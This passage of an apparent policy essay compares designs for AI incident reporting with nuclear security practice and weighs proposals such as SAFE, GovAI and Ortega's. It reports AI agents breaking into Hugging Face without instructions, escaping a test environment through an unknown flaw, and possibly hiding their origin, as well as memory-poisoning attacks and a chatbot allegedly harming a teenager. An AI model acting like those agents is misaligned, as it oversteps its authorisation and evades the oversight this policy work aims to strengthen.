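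Because the companies said so little, Bitcoin's price fell sharply and people had to rely on press reports to learn what was still safe. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The companies could perhaps have named some widely used algorithms that were unaffected, as they did with the newer US standards, although a long enough list would have shown attackers where to look.

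## Proposals for dividing AI incident reports, judged against the nuclear record

*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's website by security researcher Kathrin Grosse and AI Incident Database founder Sean McGregor, proposes something close to the nuclear division for AI. It would change how people use the OECD's common reporting form. Everyone would fill in the same basic facts, but reports of incidents caused by an attacker would carry a flag, and security specialists would handle them in a parallel process.

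Their main argument is that security specialists need information that other people don't. In one of their examples, a camera system fails to recognise some people as human. If this is an accident, the maker can discuss it openly. But if a burglar can alter his face to avoid detection, the maker needs to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it and which other cameras contain the same parts. Someone reporting an injury from a robot shouldn't have to answer questions like these.

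Grosse and McGregor also borrow a rule for publication from cybersecurity: a weakness should be made public if attackers already know about it, but kept secret until the affected systems have been patched if very few people know. This is more useful than a general principle of secrecy because it gives a reason for each delay and shows when that reason no longer applies.

The proposal calls for a clear path for moving a safety report into the security process, because it may be unclear at first whether an accident has exposed a weakness that attackers could use. It doesn't describe a path for moving a security report into the safety process. The Hugging Face break-in would have needed one, because it looked like an outside attack until OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

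*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) adds that governments should begin with security incidents because companies will resist anything else. A frank account of how a product hurt someone can help that person sue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. Governments have shared lists of software vulnerabilities for decades with much less opposition because companies also benefit from them. McGregor has spent eight years trying to get companies and governments to contribute incident data, mostly without success, so his view of the politics deserves some weight.

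Starting with security would still postpone the reports that the public most needs, such as those about chatbots that harm their users. Governments started with safety in the nuclear case, and had INES five years before the ITDB. But regulators could already demand reports from nuclear plants, and most AI developers have no such regulator. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define both safety and security incidents and begin with voluntary measures.

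### Disagreement over misuse

Dividing reports by cause requires agreement on what counts as a security incident. Grosse and McGregor include a fraud in China in which a criminal allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition. Wei and Heim (2025) exclude security incidents from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, but they use the term only for cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system. They list a $25.6 million scam among the harms that AI has contributed to.

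*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) distinguishes safety, which protects people from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from attackers. Under these definitions, someone who uses a chatbot as designed to commit fraud has not breached its security. The same fraud could therefore go in a public register under one definition of security and a restricted register under another.

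Wei and Heim's main contribution is a list of seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. Many of these choices are independent. For example, a government can make reports compulsory and still keep them confidential. Leaving out security kept the study manageable, but their recommendations therefore don't cover a theft of model weights, where the choice between publicity and secrecy is hardest.

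### Voluntary and compulsory reports

Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries, including nuclear power, and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. People won't voluntarily report mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It accepts that the law may require reports of serious incidents, but wants to keep these separate from the voluntary exchange among its members. It argues that companies would share less if warning a competitor created a duty to report to a regulator. It also thinks near misses mostly belong in the voluntary exchange, because a broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

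The Forum's members would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. The Forum says the first year of its exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not say how many warnings they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a group is learning from near misses.

Zaheed Kara takes the other side in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief. He would make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and a company's own use of its models. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. He would also test safe harbours, which shield those who report promptly from some penalties or liability.

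The Hugging Face case supports most of this. California's law did not require a report, and European law required neither an outside investigation nor shared lessons. Kara also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. With these, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day, though an agent trying to avoid detection might hide its origin.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a more precise way to define a near miss. It proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model, setting out claims and evidence that the model is not an unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit a weakness in a realistic setting. If such a user then did this with the model's help, the developer would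 have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if no harm followed.

The agency could help contain the incident, investigate the model and require every relevant developer to correct the same weakness. This last power would give AI a routine way to spread security lessons, which US nuclear plants lacked in 2003. But unless somebody else checks a developer's case, the developer could reduce its own reporting by claiming less in it. Ortega's scheme also covers only models that the public can use, so a break-in during an internal test might fall outside it, though he notes that developers could write the cases earlier.

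The worry about trivial reports is reasonable, since an agent may run into a locked file many times a day. One solution is to report minor incidents in quarterly batches, as in the ITDB. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters. They would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks, and always for model theft. They point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until they receive a report, so the law should not make proof of deception a condition for reporting.

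### The SAFE exchange

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a voluntary system with elements of both approaches. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) as a confidential way to learn from AI security incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal.

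Members would report an AI system that enters someone else's computers without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would have to meet these deadlines:

- tell affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
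- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate
- describe the repairs within 90 days

Under the draft, members' duty to report an event does not depend on intent. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain what it did, but would not excuse its operator from reporting. Members therefore do not need to establish the cause before they report.

SAFE's biggest weakness is its membership. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused several of the best-known incidents of 2026, were not members of the alliance behind it when Cybersecurity Dive covered the proposal. Governments could join only as observers without control. OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare portal for a month, which would have been hard to reconcile with SAFE's first deadline, but the exchange is voluntary and its deadlines don't bind companies that don't join.

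### Reports from outside the companies

Some researchers would rely less on developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining compulsory and voluntary reports with a channel for the public, and creating an independent agency to investigate major incidents. Having several channels helps in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's records. Most reports come through one system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of reports and add details to another 7%.

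According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), outside researchers who test AI models lack legal protection, and no central body passes on what they find. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

Reports from outsiders matter most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model can't see what people do with their copies, so *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for reports from every part of the supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents.

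### How well the nuclear comparison works

Ortega argues that nuclear power is a good model for AI because the worst events in both fields could kill thousands of people within months. He cites a 1975 estimate of up to 3,000 early deaths for nuclear power. If he is right about the danger, governments have a good reason to require developers to report incidents. But who should read the reports depends little on the scale of a possible disaster and more on practical similarities between the two fields.

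**Help to attackers.** Publishing a weakness can be more dangerous in AI than in nuclear security, because anyone with an internet connection can copy a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, while a gap in a nuclear plant's fence is useful only to someone who goes there. But attackers may not need the prompt. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. That may be changing now that AI agents can do much of the work in a sophisticated attack.

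**Time to fix a flaw.** Nuclear plants can usually guard against a weakness quickly while they work on a permanent repair. AI flaws vary more in how quickly they can be contained. A developer can quickly change the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Any fixed period of secrecy would be too long for the weaknesses that Hugging Face closed within days, or too short for the cryptographic ones announced in December 2026.

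**Recovery of stolen goods.** The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point. The danger to the public ended when Mexican police recovered the stolen cobalt, but there is no equivalent moment after a theft of model weights, because copies may remain. A rule that allowed publication only once the stolen goods were safe would therefore keep a theft of weights secret for ever. The danger may fade as models of similar ability become freely available, but nobody can predict when that will happen.

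**Early knowledge of the cause.** Nuclear officials often have to act before they know whether somebody meant harm, and the same is true in AI. AI agents leave far better records than a thief or saboteur at a nuclear site. OpenAI could work out what its agents had done from their logs, whereas investigators at Doel never identified the saboteur. But logs may be deleted before anyone notices an attack. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who slowly plants instructions in an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer than that.

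**Who holds the evidence.** Governments run the ITDB, license the people who hold radioactive material and send inspectors to nuclear plants. Other countries can also detect a large release, as Sweden did in 1986. In AI, the developer usually holds the evidence, and Fischer and Presta found that companies largely decide what to report and when. A register shared between governments, like the ITDB, would start nearly empty unless the law required companies to supply the facts. This is a good argument for Kara's rules on preserving data and for the investigative powers that Ortega and Arnold and Llerena propose.

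### Four cases under three designs

The following comparison is original analysis, not a finding from any of the proposals. It covers three ways to organise the reports:

- **Division by cause.** Accidents go in a public register. Theft, misuse and attacks go in a restricted one.
- **One confidential register.** Every report is restricted, and the public gets yearly totals, as it does from the ITDB.
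- **One report in two parts.** The basic facts are public within 30 days, the period in the SAFE draft, unless an independent official approves a delay. The sensitive details are restricted.

To make the comparison fair, suppose that the same duties apply in all three. Developers must report an event even if it hurt nobody. They must immediately warn any victim they can identify, and tell the government within 72 hours of discovering the event. Other developers can join a group that sees restricted reports within days.

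Officials, known victims and the other developers in the group would then learn much the same things at about the same time under each design. The designs differ in what information reaches everyone else, including smaller companies, independent researchers and people who don't yet know that an incident has affected them.

| Case | Division by cause | One confidential register | One report in two parts |
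|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | A yearly total | A yearly total | Which model was stolen and what it can do, within 30 days or after an approved delay |
| A user misuses a model for an attack | A yearly total | A yearly total | The kind of attack and the safeguard that failed, within 30 days or once the developer has fixed it |
| An agent breaks into a company without instructions | Nothing while it looks like an attack, then a public report within 30 days of the discovery that an agent acted alone | A yearly total | The break-in within 30 days, with the developer's name added once known |
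| A chatbot harms its user | A public report within 30 days, without private details | A yearly total | The harm and the suspected cause within 30 days, without private details |

The theft of weights is the strongest case for secrecy, at least at first. The developer and the police may want to watch the thief before shutting him out, and an early notice would warn him. Afterwards, banks and hospitals would benefit from knowing that criminals might have a powerful model without its safeguards. But a notice could attract buyers for the stolen copy, so an official might reasonably extend the delay. Under the other two designs, the public might never hear about the theft.

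In the misuse case, suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that locks a hospital's files. The hospital knows about the attack, but only the developer's logs show that the criminal used the chatbot. The developer should tell the hospital and the police immediately, and other developers need to see the prompts that got past the safeguards. The public doesn't need the prompts, but publishing a general account would help other hospitals prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish accounts like this voluntarily. A strict division by cause would keep more information about AI misuse secret than now, unless companies remained free to publish.

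The uninstructed intrusion is the hardest case for a division by cause. A strict rule would have kept Hugging Face's notice in the restricted register for at least four days, until OpenAI discovered the connection. Customers needed the notice's advice about their access tokens during that time, whoever was responsible. Even then, the 

case could not have moved to the public register in full, because the agents had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw whose details had to stay secret until the software's maker could fix it.

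A chatbot that harms its user fits the division much better. The AI Incident Database has an entry about a teenager whom a Character.AI chatbot allegedly influenced towards suicide. No attacker was involved, and the warning is clearly useful to parents. But the conversations and the family's identity may need to stay private, so even a register of accidents needs a restricted part. The family may also know about the harm long before the company does. The 72-hour deadline would not help until somebody told the company, so CSET's channel for the public matters here.

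A two-part report takes more work than either alternative because someone has to edit each public part, and a careless edit could identify a victim. All three designs also create a collection of sensitive reports that would attract attackers. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised leaks and attacks on the reporting system as risks.

### Accidents labelled as security matters

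Dividing reports by cause gives companies a reason to describe accidents as security matters, because security reports are kept from the public. An agent that escapes from a test environment has always found some weakness in it, so the developer could truthfully say that the report contains security information. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 include no clear example of a company using this label to avoid publicity, but a successful attempt would stay hidden.

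A single confidential register removes the temptation to label accidents as security incidents, but only because it keeps the accidents secret too. Under a two-part report, a company could still put too much in the restricted part, but it would have to publish that an incident had occurred, so journalists and legislators would know what to ask about.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, proposes a check on this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it should not decide alone whether publication is safe. Any exception should be narrow, written down, open to review and limited in time. Neither the ITDB nor California's exemption for incident reports has a time limit.

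An independent reviewer would still need evidence. The federal definition of a control incident helps because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which the agent's logs can usually show. If a developer blamed a hacker for its own agent's actions, a reviewer with the logs could find out. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Auditors could compare a sample of restricted reports with the underlying records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

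### Public reports and candour

The opposite worry is that companies will put less in their incident reports, or write them less honestly, if the public can read them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers could use these details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to prove fault. The NEA defends its restricted exchange of reactor reports on similar grounds, although nobody has tested its argument against a public version.

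But keeping reports from the public would not remove the fear of lawsuits. McGregor explains that courts can order a company to hand over its internal records, so even an unpublished account can end up as evidence. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make one company's products safer, but its competitors and the public would learn nothing. If companies are not candid because they fear liability, a safe harbour addresses the problem more directly than secrecy does.

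A US aviation reporting system combines the two. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to stay clear. He reported it to NASA, which runs the confidential system but cannot punish pilots. NASA protected his identity, and his prompt report gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation. Pilots can read the lessons in NASA's public database and bulletins. SAFE's sponsors cite this system as their model, but Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Still, an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little resistance to the idea.

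The immunity offered by NASA's reporting system for pilots would be easier to apply to AI than its anonymity. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but a description of an AI incident may be enough to identify the developer. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to protect companies even when people can guess who they are.

Immunity could also protect AI companies too much. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer it after the escapes of 2026. One compromise would be for regulators to reduce fines for companies that report promptly and honestly, while leaving victims free to sue. The White House's task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. But *Trump’s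 AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. Companies that expect to be sued will still be careful about what they write down, and victims can't sue over an incident they never hear about.
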